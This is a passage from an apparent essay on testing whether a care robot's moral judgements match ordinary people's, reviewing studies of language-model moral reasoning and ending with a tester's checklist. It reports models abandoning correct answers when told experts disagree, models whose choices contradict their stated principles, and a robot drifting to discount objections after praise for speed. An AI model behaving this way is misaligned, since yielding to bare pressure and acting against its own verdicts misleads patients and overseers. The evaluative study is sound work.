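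However, two people also shared less than half of their reasons. A person and a model overlap about five-sixths as much as two people do, so the title *Agreement Is Not Alignment* makes the result sound more alarming than it is. The similarity between the models stands out more. If a designer checks one model's verdict against a second model's, both may well make the same mistake.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, are more suspicious of the reasons models give. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, and had other language models sort the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at stage 4 appeal to rules and social order, while those at stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights. About half of adults reason at stage 4 and a fifth at stages 5 and 6, but 86% of the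 models' answers were at stages 5 and 6. A model's stage also hardly varied between dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the underlying reasoning.

Kasat and colleagues' evidence shows that models do not talk about morality as most adults do. The claim that reasoning is missing is much less secure. Training rewards talk of rights and dignity, and Kohlberg's scale places such talk in its highest stages, so a high score may reflect only a style of writing. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. A model could also express an ordinary verdict in lofty terms.

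Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They reanalysed MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which professional philosophers listed the points a good answer should cover. Models' free answers had covered around 60–75% of these points. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write the lists themselves, the models' lists covered 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' content. Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific. After they had 44% of the points rewritten in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

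The rise in scores is hard to interpret, because a more general point is also easier to satisfy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, went from 69.7 to 89.0, almost level with the best. Either small models reason about morality nearly as well as large ones, or the rewritten test no longer separates good answers from mediocre ones. Language models also rewrote the test and scored the answers. Since the philosophers set the standard, the scores don't show how well models match ordinary people's judgements.

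Machidon and colleagues found that models used a narrower range of moral reasons than people, while Zhu and Lazar found that models raised more points than the philosophers did. These findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because the first task was to pick the reasons for a verdict and the second was to list everything worth considering. A model can list a broken promise among twenty points and still ignore it when reaching a verdict.

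A tester learns more by changing one fact in a case and seeing whether the verdict changes. Suppose a care robot has promised a man that it will not tell his daughter he missed lunch. The tester asks people and the robot's model to judge the case with and without the promise. If the promise changes 30% of people's verdicts but never changes the model's prediction, the model gives promises less weight than people do, whatever reasons it writes down.

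### Pressure and rewording

A patient's son might tell the robot nurse that every expert would approve the dose. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how language models respond to this kind of pressure. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, each with two answers, and added a note claiming that experts or most respondents favoured one answer. They collected 972,000 responses in all.

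The harmful rate is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the note recommends the wrong one. The beneficial rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the note recommends the right one. The asymmetry, A, is the beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate, and it is above 1 if a model follows good advice more readily than bad.

| Questions | Correct before any note | Harmful rate | Beneficial rate | Average A |
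|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral advice from bad, but the first column of figures suggests another explanation. On moral questions, the models' first answers were right no more often than chance. If those answers had nothing to do with the official ones, the answers counted as correct were a random half, and models would abandon them as readily as the rest. A would then be close to 1 however well the models could judge advice. The low starting score is suspicious because Machidon and colleagues found that even the weakest of their seven models matched people on 78.5% of items from the same dataset. Something may have gone wrong when Kim and Flanigan turned the items into two-option questions.

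Their figures still show that an unsupported claim can easily change some models' answers. Given the strongest notes, GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its correct moral answers and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2%. When GPT-4o had to reason briefly first, it abandoned 34.1%. An instruction to ignore outside opinion unless the evidence supported it cut the figure to 3.6%, but GPT-4o then also accepted far fewer corrections.

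Testers of this proposal need to take care with the note about what most people favour. A robot that predicts what most people think should take account of a genuine report that most people favour an option, but not of the same claim from an impatient visitor. Designers can have the robot accept survey results only from its own data, and testers can then check that it ignores all other claims about public opinion.

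Wording can change a model's verdicts even without any pressure, as it did with Delphi. Kim and Flanigan mention research in which switching between yes and no framings of a question reversed models' moral decisions. Zhu and Lazar cite another study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

Rewording a case can change people's verdicts as well as a model's, so a model whose verdicts never changed would not match people's judgements. The tester should put each reworded case to a new group of people. If they answer the same way as the group that saw the original wording, the model should also give the same answer to both versions. If the groups' answers differ, the rewording has probably changed what the question means to people, and the designers need to decide which version describes the robot's situation.

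### Dilemmas as benchmarks

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that researchers misuse philosophers' dilemmas when they use them as benchmarks for machines. A benchmark is a dataset with a measure of success, such as the share of images that a program labels correctly. It needs correct answers, and dilemmas are designed not to have them. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in a 1967 essay about abortion, and her purpose was not to settle what someone should do in that case. Philosophers compare it with similar cases, such as pushing someone onto the track, and look for the feature that explains why their intuitions change. LaCroix argues that a machine doesn't pass a test of ethics by choosing what most people chose in a survey. Researchers who think it does make a category mistake, according to LaCroix, because they treat facts about people's opinions as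 moral facts.

LaCroix accepts that such data are the right tool for measuring what society finds acceptable. That is most of what a tester needs here, because a robot that follows lay judgements is supposed to match people's opinions. His objection applies to how a manufacturer might describe the result. It makes no sense to call a car "85% ethical", even if it agrees with 85% of respondents. He worries that companies will blur this distinction, since customers are more likely to trust a product they believe has moral principles.

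Dilemmas are also a poor sample of a robot's work. A ward robot may never have to choose who dies, but every day it will deal with promises, excuses, privacy and people who want its attention first. Everyday cases can expose mistakes that a set of dilemmas would miss. In one item that Machidon and colleagues used, a man thinks he deserves a good word from a customer because he sold him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable. The three leading models did not, apparently because they applied a more formal standard of entitlement. A robot that made the same mistake could misjudge many small favours between patients.

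The test should still include a few dilemmas, because they show what the robot does when every option is bad. The tester should report their results separately. When people are evenly divided on a dilemma, the tester can check whether the model predicts that division, but cannot mark either choice as an error.

### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A moral Turing test limits the conversation to morality. In the modified version that Aharoni and colleagues used in 2024, people first rate the quality of moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them, then guess which came from a machine. Kasat and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Garcia and colleagues (2024), in which people preferred language models' moral judgements to those of humans and were only slightly better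 than chance at identifying the models' judgements. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in how much moral expertise people thought it had.

A robot could do well on such ratings and still do what most people think is wrong. Suppose 100 people read a robot's explanation of why it refused to give a patient the morphine (invented figures). Eighty rate it as better argued than a nurse's, but only 40 would have refused the dose, so the robot scores 80% on quality and 40% on agreement. In another case, a nurse who just says "No, that's not safe" might get a poor rating for a verdict that nearly everyone shares.

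Whether people can guess that a machine made a judgement has little to do with whether they agree with it. They may recognise a machine by its long sentences even if its verdict is the same as theirs. According to Dickerson and colleagues, people may also give less weight to a moral decision once they believe that an AI made it, so their rating depends partly on what the tester tells them about the source.

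A good explanation can also distort the test by changing people's minds. If respondents read the robot's argument before they give their own verdict, some will adopt its view, and the robot will appear to have predicted a judgement that it helped to produce. People should therefore judge the case before they read the explanation. Their ratings of explanations can still be useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether nurses understand the reason for a refusal.

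### Testing what the robot does

All of these language model studies tested written answers. A robot that says it would be wrong to read a patient's letters aloud may still read them when someone tells it to sort the post. Written questions also don't test the other steps of the robot's decision cycle, such as perceiving the scene and listing the options. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 test based on first-person videos, in which the best models were far worse than people at identifying appropriate behaviour.

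Dickerson and colleagues mention research that found models' decisions did not always match their stated moral beliefs. Kasat and colleagues found a similar mismatch within single answers, where some models appealed to high principles but chose an option that better fitted a lower stage of moral reasoning. The mismatch was largest in medium-sized models such as Llama 4 Scout. Because the choice was only another statement in the same answer, this shows that some models contradict themselves, but it doesn't show that they act against what they say. The text adventure games came closer to testing conduct, because the agent's commands had consequences in the game.

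A tester can measure both by presenting each case twice, first as a written question and then as a task in a simulated ward. The results for the log's 200 nontrivial cases might look like this (again with invented figures).

| | Action matches people's judgement | Action does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Written verdict matches | 140 | 40 |
| Written verdict does not match | 10 | 10 |

The robot's written verdicts match people's judgements in 180 of 200 cases (90%), but its actions match in only 150 (75%). In 40 of the 50 cases where it acted wrongly, its written verdict was right, so a better judgement model would not help much. For these 40 cases, the tester can give the judgement model the description that the robot produced from its own camera. If the verdict is now wrong, the robot misread the scene; otherwise, the fault lies in the list of options or in how the robot weighed the verdict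 against its task.

These results can go out of date. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the program around a language model may use feedback on the system's actions to adjust its behaviour. A robot praised for fast deliveries may gradually give people's objections less weight, even though nobody has changed its judgement model.

### A checklist for testers

1. Pick out the nontrivial cases before looking at what the robot did, and report them separately.
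2. Beside the robot's score, give the score of one person predicting the others and the score for guessing.
3. Compare predicted percentages with real ones, and keep the cases that divide people.
4. Take most cases from the robot's everyday work, and report dilemmas on their own.
5. Change one fact at a time, and check that the robot's verdict shifts when people's verdicts do.
6. Reword the cases for both people and the robot, and add claims that it ought to ignore.
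7. Record people's verdicts before they read the robot's explanation.
8. Test actions as well as answers, in simulation first.
9. Repeat the test whenever the model, the software around it or the robot's workplace changes.
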